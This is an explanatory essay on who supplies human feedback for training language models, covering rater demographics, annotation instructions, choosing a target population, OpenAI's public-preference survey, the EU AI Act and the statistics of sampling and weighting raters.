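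Ouyang and colleagues also split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of raters in the remaining group with 69.6%. The small gap suggests that the raters were similar. But they had all passed the same test, so the experiment can't show how well the models would have predicted the choices of people who failed it.

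Whether a narrow pool is a problem depends on what the raters are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that if raters are meant to extend the designers' judgement to new cases, we should expect the pool to resemble the designers. If they are meant to reflect a community's standards, removing people who disagree with the designers defeats that purpose.

Dropping the agreement test doesn't widen a pool by itself. Bai and colleagues chose raters for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, without filtering on agreement, but the group was still 79% White and two-thirds had a degree. Selecting people by how well they write probably favours those whose education resembled the researchers'.

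### English and the platforms

About 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English by an automatic count, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true figure might be 99% or higher. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, who for most of the project had joined through a waiting list that began with the company's employees. Rating English prompts requires good English, which favours people from countries where many learn it and, within those countries, people with more schooling. When a prompt was in another language, raters sometimes used a translation service and judged the result.

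A newer rule may have a similar effect. The internal guidance that Cox obtained bars contractors who review other contractors' work from using AI, including Grammarly and AI translation. The rule is meant to keep machine-written judgements out of the data, but it is hardest on people who write English as a second language.

The French government's comparison site is an exception to the dominance of English. *compar:IA* (2026) describes how the site collects prompts and votes mainly in French and plans to expand to other European languages, with a target of tens of thousands of votes in each. The data doesn't yet include information about who the voters are, though broad user categories may be added.

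Recruitment platforms narrow the pool further. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) didn't ask its raters where they lived, and instead cites a 2018 study of Mechanical Turk, in which 75% of workers were in the United States and 16% in India. A developer who posts a task there without setting quotas will mostly get workers from those two countries. Bai and colleagues tried international workers on the site and judged from spot checks that these workers' data was considerably worse, though they say they didn't study this systematically. Researchers doing spot checks may also mistake an unfamiliar preference for poor work when raters come from a different culture.

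Quotas make recruiting raters harder. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) notes that each demographic filter sharply reduces the number of available participants, which raises both the cost and the time needed. If 2% of a platform's 10,000 workers are in a given country, half of those workers are women, and a fifth of the women are over 55, a developer looking for women over 55 in that country has 20 people to choose from.

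### Pay, supervision and the law

Lower wages should draw developers to poorer countries, and for some work they have. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that outsourced workers in Kenya had helped make ChatGPT less toxic. Anthropic, by contrast, paid its Upwork red-teamers $20 an hour in 2022. Wages alone therefore can't explain why the documented pools include so few Africans.

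Supervision is probably a bigger obstacle. Stiennon and colleagues answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. Ouyang and colleagues kept their group of raters small to make close communication easier. Every additional country makes such arrangements harder. The guidelines may need translating, questions arrive overnight, and the researchers need someone who can tell whether an unexpected label reflects carelessness or a local custom.

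Collecting several labels per comparison is also expensive. Ouyang and colleagues say cost is why most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater. Stiennon and colleagues also usually collected one label per comparison, even though taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. *Multilingual Large Language Models* cites an estimate that Meta spent around $8 million on preference data for its 2023 model Llama 2. If each comparison had one label, having one rater in each of eight regions label every comparison would have cost about $64 million at the same rates.

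Legal constraints can also make it harder to recruit a diverse pool. Ouyang and colleagues write that they couldn't hire contractors by demographic group for legal reasons, so they asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about, and used the answers in choosing the team. Those answers measure applicants' confidence, and a confident outsider can still be wrong about what offends a group.

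### Confidentiality

Raters now read real user conversations. According to Cox, contractors on Project Lily don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's past chats, which can include where the person lives. OpenAI removes personal details with a filtering model and acknowledges that some get through. A company has good reason to show such material only to people it can vet and bind by contract, which probably makes it less willing to recruit widely.

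Confidentiality also makes the pool hard to study. The contractors spoke to Cox anonymously because their employers forbid them to talk to the press. An independent researcher trying to repeat the 2022 surveys would have trouble finding the raters, and the raters could lose their jobs by answering.

### The move to specialists

Much of the new money goes to people with professional experience. *OpenAI Is Paying Ex-Investment Bankers $150 an Hour to Train Its AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a team of more than 100 bankers, many formerly at JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs or Morgan Stanley, who build financial models for OpenAI to train its AI on. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering advanced questions for OpenAI's use, on subjects such as gene regulation. Each question took about two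 hours on average, so an answer cost around $200. Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* cites a Bloomberg figure that Mercor alone pays its contractors more than $2 million a day.

This hiring makes the pool more varied in one respect, occupation. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) describes a project with 3,000 to 4,000 specialists in hundreds of occupations, including animal husbandry, soil science and commercial flying. InstructGPT's 40 contractors couldn't have covered that many occupations.

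The effect on geography may be the opposite. One 2026 Mercor listing, *ChatGPT Power User*, is open only to people in the United States. Participants share their ChatGPT history and do no rating, but they get priority for some later projects. One listing isn't enough to determine where Mercor's workforce lives.

For the question about gene regulation, a specialist's country hardly matters. It matters more in law, where a good answer in Texas may be wrong in Kerala, and in any field where the expert also judges tone or how bluntly to give bad news. Expertise in banking doesn't make someone's preferences on these matters representative.

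### Where raters live and whose standard they apply

A pool of raters may be narrow because its members live in few places or because they all apply the same standard, and either can happen without the other. InstructGPT had raters of at least ten nationalities, but they worked from OpenAI's instructions and took difficult cases to its researchers. Anthropic's 2022 raters were mostly in one country, but the researchers largely let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a later dataset that was broader in both respects, with raters in five countries who gave their own opinions.

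Suppose a developer in San Francisco hires raters in Manila or Nairobi and gives them a guide that says which answers are too blunt, too religious or too political. If they follow it well, their labels will resemble those of San Francisco raters who do the same. The labels will show little of how people in Kenya or the Philippines would have judged the answers without the guide, even though the developer can truthfully call the pool international.

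A guide can hide disagreement like that between the two groups with different mourning customs. Those groups were 70 percentage points apart, which lowered agreement in the mixed pool by 0.206. If a guide determines 80% of each group's choices and leaves the other 20% to the raters' own judgement, the gap shrinks to 14 points. The loss of agreement is proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to 0.008. The developer would see a diverse pool with consistent labels, and might conclude that the groups hardly disagree.

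Guides still leave raters some room for judgement. A Project Lily guide calls for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", and people differ about how much warmth is appropriate from a machine. For their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from an assistant themselves, so Filipino and Bangladeshi raters used their own judgement in those cases. But raters who know that a reviewer will check their work have a reason to guess what the reviewer would prefer.

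### Are most pools regionally narrow?

Nobody can verify the common criticism that most human feedback comes from a few countries, usually Western ones, because no public list of feedback pipelines exists and the companies with the most users don't publish figures on where their feedback comes from.

The older evidence is mixed. Anthropic's two pools from 2022 fit the criticism well. OpenAI's 2020 pool was three-quarters American or Filipino, which is narrow but not simply Western. In the InstructGPT survey, no nationality made up more than 22% of respondents. That pool's weakness was its size, since one Zimbabwean and one Brazilian can't show how opinion varies within their countries. Researchers have since recruited people across many countries for datasets such as PRISM, but that doesn't show that companies train their main models on these datasets.

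The documents do support the narrower claim that, up to 2022, paid raters at OpenAI and Anthropic worked almost entirely in English and had far more education than average, and that a few dozen of them supplied most of the labels. To show whether this has changed, a developer would need to publish each country's share of the labels, not just of the raters, and the instructions those raters followed.

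## Deciding whose judgement the labels should stand for

Before recruiting raters, a developer has to decide whether each label should record a fact, the correct reading of a rule, or what some group of people would prefer. The make-up of the rater pool matters most when labels record preferences, and the developer then also has to specify whose preferences to record.

### Facts, rules and open questions

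Some questions have a correct answer, so raters who answer them differently can't all be right. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give the example of counting how often the name "Susan" appears in a document.

Other questions depend on a policy. Suppose a developer's rule forbids the model from giving instructions for forging official documents. A user asks how to forge adoption papers, and the model refuses but mentions which details officials usually check. One rater marks the answer acceptable and another marks it a violation. Either one of them has misread the rule, or the rule doesn't make clear whether hints count as instructions. The developer could settle the matter by rewriting the rule, but recruiting a more diverse pool of raters wouldn't settle it.

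People may reasonably differ on many questions. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI dataset of people's criteria for good answers, includes a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to keep to economics, without moral or religious comment. Others wanted it to explain the Islamic context or point out the drawbacks for women. All of them may have understood the task and done it carefully. Their disagreement shows what they value, and a developer who discards it loses much of the information it paid to collect.

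A single answer can raise all of these questions. The answer about Senegal might contain a false statistic, break a rule about citing sources and still have the tone that most people prefer. Raters who are asked only which answer is "better" have to decide for themselves how much each point matters, so it is safer to ask about accuracy, compliance and preference separately.

It isn't always obvious whether a question is purely factual. Even naming the object in a photograph can depend on the rater's language. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes apparent errors by Venezuelan raters that arose because some Spanish words cover slightly different sets of objects from their English translations. Kraus and Kroll recommend that the developer run a small pilot and then check, for each disagreement, whether clearer instructions would remove it.

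### Prescriptive and descriptive instructions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of instructing raters. Under prescriptive instructions, raters apply the developer's standard, whatever they think of it, while under descriptive instructions they give their own judgement.

The researchers tested the difference by having 60 Mechanical Turk workers in Britain label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They chose tweets likely to provoke disagreement, since earlier raters had split two to one on every one. They randomly assigned 20 workers to each of three instructions. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, corrects agreement for chance in much the same way as Krippendorff's alpha.

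| Instruction | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (with a detailed guide) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (with a short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement among twenty raters would be about 74% if 17 of them agreed on the label for each tweet, and about 94% if a single rater dissented on two-thirds of the tweets and nobody dissented on the rest.

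The group given the short definition had a question worded as a rule, but its members agreed no more than the people who gave their personal feelings, and the tweets that divided them weren't systematically different. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little guidance tend to apply their own views. A developer who writes two sentences of policy may therefore be collecting raters' opinions while believing it is collecting policy labels.

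Descriptive labels are useful for finding out what people think, which items they disagree on and how acceptable a model's answer would be to its users. But they require many raters per item. Röttger and colleagues mention one study, for example, that collected toxicity labels from 641 people for only 15 texts. Low agreement in such data doesn't necessarily mean that the raters did poor work.

Prescriptive labels suit a developer who wants a model to apply one policy consistently. Low agreement between raters is then a useful sign that they have misapplied the guide or that the guide is inadequate. The drawback is that the guide takes work to write and learn. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. Because no guide covers every case, Röttger and colleagues recommend a diverse group of raters even for prescriptive work.

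Strict guides can also produce agreement on the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and concentrated on getting raters to agree. The raters did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

The purpose raters infer from a question can change their labels. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on that description. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the forbidden features, perhaps because they were thinking of the consequences for the wearer. A developer therefore can't safely reuse factual labels as judgements about whether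 a rule was broken.

Projects go wrong when they mix the two kinds of instruction without saying so. Raters for one hate speech dataset that Röttger and colleagues examined had 11 detailed criteria, but one was whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag, and each rater had to decide what "problematic" meant. InstructGPT's final evaluations also mixed the two, by leaving borderline cases to the raters' own preferences. If 30% of raters dissent in such a project, nobody can tell whether they misread the rule or disagreed about the part left to them. The labels are then unreliable both as a record of the policy and as a survey of opinion.

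*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually don't note which guideline they relied on. If they had to name it, a developer could see which labels were based on the written policy and which on personal judgement.

### Candidate populations

A developer that wants people's own judgements needs a target population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a claim to represent human preferences can't be tested until it specifies whose preferences define success. Only 29 of the 70 works they reviewed met their requirement to state both what the model should do with disagreement and which real population it should be compared with.

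Current users are the easiest people for a company to reach. Kraus and Kroll argue for representing them whenever they need to agree with a model's decisions, for example about which points a summary should keep. But a user base leaves out people the product already serves badly. If a chatbot writes poor Wolof, few Wolof speakers will use it, and ratings from its users will give the company little reason to improve its Wolof.

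Including everyone affected would bring in people who never use the model, such as job applicants whose CVs it screens. This seems fairest in principle, but nobody has a list of these people to sample from. The model's decisions also affect some people more than others, and Fleisig and colleagues object that averaging labels ignores who will bear the consequences.

Citizens of a country are much easier to define, and a census shows how many belong to each age group or region. But a national total can hide large errors. In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, a country has two groups of equal size. Option A appeals to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, but a model predicts the reverse. Its national figure of 50% is correct, even though its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

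A developer may instead ask the people most exposed to a harm to label it. Röttger and colleagues cite a project that had women journalists label harassment aimed at them. These raters may recognise threats that outsiders miss. But *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) distinguishes belonging to a marginalised group from having the valuable standpoint associated with it, so filling a demographic quota does not guarantee that raters have that standpoint. Reading abuse is also unpleasant, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that the work may unduly burden minorities if they get no better service in return.

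Experts are the natural choice where judging harm requires specialist knowledge, such as whether two medicines are dangerous together. Their knowledge helps less in deciding how much risk is acceptable for a useful answer. In DICES, expert labels differed from the crowd's majority label on about a third of conversations, so the choice between experts and the crowd can matter a great deal.

The prompt about Senegal shows how the choice of population can change a label. Suppose answer 1 lists only the economic advantages of polygyny, and answer 2 also lists the disadvantages for women. Suppose also that 70% of people who have lived in a polygynous household prefer answer 2, but only 40% of other people do. These figures are invented.

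| Target population | Have lived in a polygynous household | Prefer answer 2 | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current users | 10% | 43% | Answer 1 |
| Everyone affected | 20% | 46% | Answer 1 |
| Citizens of Senegal | 40% | 52% | Answer 2 |
| People who have lived in such households | 100% | 70% | Answer 2 |

Each person's opinion is the same in every row. The label changes once more than a third of the population has lived in such a household, because 0.7 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.5. Economists who study the region could choose either answer, depending on which is more accurate about the evidence.

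Much of the apparent change comes from recording only which answer won. The share preferring answer 2 is only nine points higher among citizens (52%) than among users (43%), but that is enough to reverse the majority label. A developer who kept the shares would see that both populations are closely divided.

### One standard or recorded disagreement

Some developers would rather not depend on any population's preferences. They can instead write one standard and train raters to apply it.

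One reason to write the standard down is predictability, because a company that builds a service on a model needs to know beforehand what the model will refuse to do. Another is accountability, because people can object to a written standard much more easily than to one that exists only as a pattern in thousands of comparisons. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's rulebook as a public reference point that people can use to understand and criticise the company's approach.

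The usual objection to written guidelines is that somebody still has to choose the standard. Publishing the guidelines lets outsiders criticise that choice but gives them no power to change it. Röttger and colleagues see accountability as an advantage of written guidelines, but they also warn that the process may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it.

Supporters of a single standard also argue that judging harm takes expert knowledge. A rater who sees one conversation may reasonably find a persuasive political message harmless, but someone at the company has to consider what would happen if the model wrote a million such messages, each tailored to its reader.

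But experts don't have all the relevant knowledge. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which raters who weren't Black were more likely to label African American English as toxic. Black raters in such a pool might be outvoted because they understood the text better. Fleisig and colleagues trace part of the problem to two meanings of "bias". A rater whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, even though the average may reflect the other raters' prejudice.

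Fazelpour and Fleisher give the strongest practical reason for keeping disagreement. They argue that discarding minority views can make a system less accurate as well as less fair, since majority voting may throw out the judgements of the people who know most. But they think only disagreement relevant to the task deserves protection, and that a developer needs reasons for deciding which disagreement is relevant.

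Majorities with harmful views are a harder problem. If 60% of a country's people despise a religious minority, a representative sample of raters will include people who share that contempt in the same proportion, and a majority vote will turn it into the label. A fixed rule against demeaning people for their religion would prevent this. Those who want to preserve disagreement among raters can answer that majority voting is at fault, and that separate records would at least show the minority's objections. They are right, but the records don't protect anyone until the developer decides to give those objections more weight, and the developer needs a separate standard for making that decision.

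The legitimacy argument is that people who have to live with a model's behaviour should have some say in it. Defenders of a single standard fairly reply that raters aren't an electorate. Raters are paid, they mostly volunteer through recruitment platforms, and the public can't remove them or ask them to explain themselves. A company can learn what people want from a survey without gaining a mandate from them.

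Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and treat preserving disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). On their account, researchers first discarded disagreement as error and later kept it because it improved their models. They think developers should now keep it whether or not it improves accuracy, because the variety of human values is part of what a model should be aligned with. Accepting this still leaves open what the model should say to each user, who will usually get one answer.

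For such cases, they suggest following the courts. When judges disagree, the majority issues one binding ruling and the dissenters publish their reasons, which later courts can use. A developer could similarly apply one rule and keep each rater's label and explanation. This seems best where a model needs a firm rule, as with forged documents, because it keeps the model predictable and leaves evidence for changing the rule later. It is less necessary for the answer about Senegal, where a model can present several views or ask what the user wants to know.

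### OpenAI's survey of public preferences

OpenAI has tried to combine a single standard with public input. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, on subjects where people's values differ, and explained their choices. Participants had to read English but could write their explanations in their own language. About a third lived in the United States, which has around 4% of the world's people.

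The participants didn't read the Model Spec. OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 rank the same answers according to the Spec, then compared its rankings with the participants'. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

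The 80% figure partly reflects the ranking model itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model read it. The figure is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the remaining disagreement was spread evenly or came mostly from a few countries or groups.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. Only the researcher noticed that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher couldn't read every response in a much larger survey.

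Company staff then decided which proposals to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, reproduces one accepted change, which clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic or politician. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of mass manipulation. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had better safeguards.

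The public therefore influenced the outcome but didn't have the final say. OpenAI had good reason to consider risks that participants couldn't see in single conversations, and its refusal on tailored political content is a fair example of the case for expert judgement. But it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It also focused on widely shared preferences and left disagreement among participants for later research.

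In *CoVal*, which came from the same survey, Hitzig and colleagues released the criteria in two versions. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, with about 15 per prompt. The core version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated ones, and the researchers say it often reflects the dominant views in their pool. For the Senegal prompt, the core version includes criteria for a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality. It omits both the request for Islamic context and the request to leave out moral and religious comment.

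In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt, the scores matched the averaged order for about 75% of pairs. The two versions did about equally well. The criteria thus predicted the combined ranking better than individual choices, and a developer who checked only the combined ranking would hardly notice what the core version had dropped.

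### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act will limit developers' choice of data for high-risk systems. The data used to train, validate and test these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. It must also have suitable statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the people on whom the system is meant to be used.

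High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. A system built to screen job applicants could be high-risk, while a general chatbot built on the same model isn't high-risk just because many people use it.

These obligations don't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, or serving as their safety components, the law firm VdA gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This may make it easier to check how a system treats different groups.

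Article 10 includes labelling among the practices that developers must manage properly, but it doesn't explicitly require raters to be representative. A company could collect CVs from every region and occupation, ask three recruiters in one office to label the promising ones, and argue that its data was representative of the applicants. The labels would still reflect only those three recruiters' idea of a good candidate.

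## Recruiting and weighting a representative sample

To sample a target population, survey researchers start from a sampling frame, a list to draw people from, such as all the postal addresses in a country. If everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, the researchers can calculate how far their results are likely to be from the population's. AI developers rarely have such a list, and most recruit from online platforms where people sign up for paid tasks and choose which ones to take. Nobody knows how likely a given member of the population was to end up in the pool, so the true error may be larger than the usual margin of error, which assumes random selection.

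*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) shows how uneven a recruitment list can be. The researchers recruited in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform for research studies. Prolific had 111,572 members who were fluent in English, about two-thirds of them in the United States or Britain. The researchers wanted people who lived in the country where they were born. Under that rule, all 6,584 eligible members in Africa were in South Africa, and Asia outside Israel had only 32. No later step can add people who are missing from the list, such as Kenyan farmers, to the sample.

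The developer then usually sets quotas. To get 300 raters, half of them women, it opens 150 places for women and 150 for men, and closes each set when it is full. In a census-matched sample, the quotas come from census shares. Within each quota, the places still go to whoever volunteers first. A sample can also have the right number of women and the right number of people over 65 but hardly any women over 65. Prolific's census-matched samples don't match such combinations, according to Kirk and colleagues, and if places for over-65s stay empty for too long, Prolific gives them to other people.

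If a group makes up 2% of the population, a sample of 1,000 raters that matches the population will include about 20 of its members, too few to show how opinion divides within the group. The developer can oversample the group by recruiting 100 of its members and 900 other people, then counting each member as a fifth of a person in the overall results. This reduces the precision of the overall results about as much as losing 66 of the 1,000 raters would.

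### The cost of weighting

Weighting means counting some raters more than others so that the sample's make-up matches the target population's. A rater's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 raters come from region X and 100 from region Y, while the target population is 60% X and 40% Y. Each rater in X gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 2/3, and each rater in Y gets 0.4/0.1 = 4. If 70% of people in X and 30% in Y prefer answer 1, the unweighted share preferring it is 66%, while the weighted share is 54%, which is correct for the target population.

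But each rater in Y now counts six times as much as a rater in X, so the result depends heavily on which 100 people happened to sign up there. A standard formula measures the loss of precision:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is a rater's weight and Σ means the sum over all raters. The weights add up to 900 × 2/3 + 100 × 4 = 1,000, and their squares add up to 900 × 4/9 + 100 × 16 = 2,000. The effective sample size is 1,000²/2,000 = 500, so the developer's 1,000 paid raters give only the precision of 500 equally weighted raters. On an evenly split question, the margin of error rises from 3.1 to 4.4 percentage points.

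That tradeoff is worthwhile here because weighting removes an error of 12 points. If the regions differed by only two points, the unweighted result would be off by just 0.6 points, and weighting would not be worthwhile.

Recruiting more people in region X would barely help. Even with unlimited raters there, the effective sample size couldn't exceed 625, because the same 100 people would still determine 40% of the result. Adding 100 raters in region Y instead would raise it to 833. If Y had supplied only ten of the original 1,000 raters, the effective sample size would have been 61.

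### Demographics and values

Weighting works only if the raters in each group would judge the answers much as the rest of that group would. Matching on age, sex and ethnicity doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 30% of a country's people have a degree but 60% of the raters do, and that this holds in every combination of age, sex and ethnicity. If 70% of graduates and 40% of other people prefer answer 1, the true share is 49%, but the raters' share is 58%. Matching the sample to the census on those three traits would not reduce this 9-point error, and neither would recruiting ten times as many people in the same way.

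The developer could also ask raters about their education and weight by it, but online workers differ from the public in ways that are harder to measure. They use the internet a lot, work for an hourly fee and pick tasks that interest them. About 84% of the people in PRISM had already used a language model, either directly or inside another product, and a few said they had used one in similar studies. Someone who reads chatbot answers every week may judge them differently from someone seeing one for the first time.

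Each extra characteristic also multiplies the number of combinations to fill. Six age groups, two sexes and five ethnic groups make 60 combinations. Three levels of education would raise that to 180, and three political leanings to 540, far too many for 300 raters. Kirk and colleagues point out that some quotas come out as a fraction of a person, such as 0.83 of a Black woman aged 18 to 24, and can't be filled exactly. A developer can instead adjust the weights for one characteristic at a time until the totals for every characteristic match the population, but some combinations may still be badly over- or underrepresented.

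### PRISM

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Prolific offered census-matched samples only for the United States, where the final sample had 386 people, and Britain, where it had 341. Elsewhere, the researchers ran separate recruitment studies, mostly one per country. They spread participants across regions, capped each of these countries at 100 people, and balanced men and women where they could.

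The participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought AI should behave. Then 1,396 of them talked with language models. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the person's values, and two about something controversial where they lived. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they rated highest. No guidelines defined a good answer. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, each linked to a profile of the person who rated it, so other researchers can reweight the sample or take out part of it.

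Even the census-matched samples did not fully match the census. Cyberattacks interrupted some participants, and other people had taken their places by the time they came back. The American sample had too many White and middle-aged people. Kirk and colleagues then selected a subset of each sample to fit the census better, which left 243 people in the British sample and 230 in the American one. The groups' shares were now within about seven percentage points of the census, but the British sample still had too few people over 65 and the American one too many White people. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that cutting a sample to fit the characteristics they measured makes it smaller, and that a smaller sample is more likely to be unrepresentative on those they didn't measure.

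The full PRISM dataset is less representative of the world's population. About 65% of participants were White, 59% had a degree and 48% lived in the United States or Britain. Half were non-religious, while 31 people were Muslim and five were Hindu. Nobody lived in India, China or Nigeria, and 94% of those born in the Middle East were from Israel. About 99% of the text was in English. PRISM covers far more countries than the pools of 2020 to 2022, but its participants are English-speaking online workers, as the researchers stress.

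Its participants' rankings of the models varied by region. Among the small models, Mistral-7B rose seven places with people from Africa, and Llama-7B fell seven places with people from Asia. But there were at most 118 African participants and 60 Asian ones, and the researchers found that even 100 people drawn at random from the whole dataset gave noisy rankings.

### Who chooses and who benefits

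Kirk and colleagues also tested how the choice of raters affects everyone else. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people at random from the census-matched samples, and panels of 100 men, 100 White people and 100 people aged 45 or over. For each panel, they chose whichever of the 21 existing models the panel had rated highest on average, as a substitute for the ideal of training a new model on the panel's feedback. They then measured how well the chosen model suited various parts of the population.

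Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that suited people badly. Panels of 100 American men also served the whole US sample worse than representative panels of 100 Americans did. But panels of 100 White Americans appeared to serve the whole sample better than representative panels did, while leaving non-white people worse off.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose White people make up 70% of a population and rate model A at 70 out of 100 and model B at 66. Everyone else rates A at 50 and B at 58. The population's average is 64 for A and 63.6 for B. A large White panel will nearly always pick A. A mixed panel will often pick B by chance, because the two averages are close. The White panel's choices therefore give the population a slightly higher average rating, but everyone else more often gets the model they rate eight points lower.

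The result doesn't show that White raters are better judges. Asking the majority group can work well for a developer who cares only about average satisfaction, but a developer who also cares about minorities has to look at their results separately. The result is also weak evidence about Americans in general, because the panels and the people whose satisfaction the researchers measured came from the same few hundred participants, and White people were over-represented among them. Kirk and colleagues warn that differences between panels could be due to chance in such small samples. Groups may also have preferred different models because they brought up different topics, and the experiment can't separate this from a difference in taste.

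No single model was most people's first choice. Participants in the US sample chose the most popular model only 45% of the time when it appeared, usually alongside three others. They would have chosen it less often if it had appeared alongside all 20 other models. A representative panel can find the model with the broadest support, but most people may still prefer other models.

### More items or more raters per item

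Measuring how a group divides on one item takes many raters from that group. The 95% margin of error for a share p among n randomly chosen raters is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If opinion is evenly split, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.25/0.1², or about 96 raters. Twelve groups would need about 1,150 raters per item. At PRISM's pay of £9 an hour, and assuming one minute per label, that would cost about £173 for one item and £173,000 for a thousand. Estimating the difference between two groups to within 10 points would take twice as many raters in each.

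The calculation changes if the developer wants only an average over many items, such as the share of a model's answers that people find acceptable. With N items and K different raters for each, the variance of that average is:

variance = (variance between items)/N + (variance between raters on the same item)/(N × K)

With a fixed budget of N × K labels (N items with K raters each), the estimate is most precise when each item gets one rater. The variance between raters adds the same amount of error however the developer divides the labels, while the variance between items adds less as N grows. Suppose the developer buys 1,000 labels, the variance between items is 0.05 and the variance between raters is 0.20. The margin of error is 3.1 points with 1,000 items and one rater each, 5.2 points with 100 items and ten raters each, and 14 points with ten items and 100 raters each. But with one rater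 per item, the developer can't tell which items raters disagree on.

When comparing two models, it can help to have more raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, in simulations based on seven datasets, collecting up to 100 ratings per item could make a comparison more reproducible than spreading the same budget over more items. Also using simulations, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found in *Forest vs Tree* that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for every dataset on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

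Those simulations treated every rating as if it came from a different person. In practice, one person rates many items, and some people are consistently strict. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, therefore resampled real raters along with their habits. They simulated two models, one that answered as the human raters did and one that did the same but with 30% of its responses scrambled, and counted the ratings needed to tell them apart. In a toxicity dataset where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, a comparison based on the most common labels needed 500 ratings if the analysis ignored the batches and 2,500 if it accounted for them.

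The best way to divide the budget also depended on the measure. On DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, the measure based on the most common labels needed 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per conversation. A measure that used the full spread of labels needed only 1,000 ratings, with 100 raters per conversation.

That second design covers ten conversations, and it worked because the researchers had spread the faults evenly across the simulated model's responses, so any ten conversations would reveal them. A real model might be worse only on questions about medicine or religion, and ten conversations could easily miss that. A developer who needs both breadth and detail could collect a few labels on many items and many labels on a smaller set.

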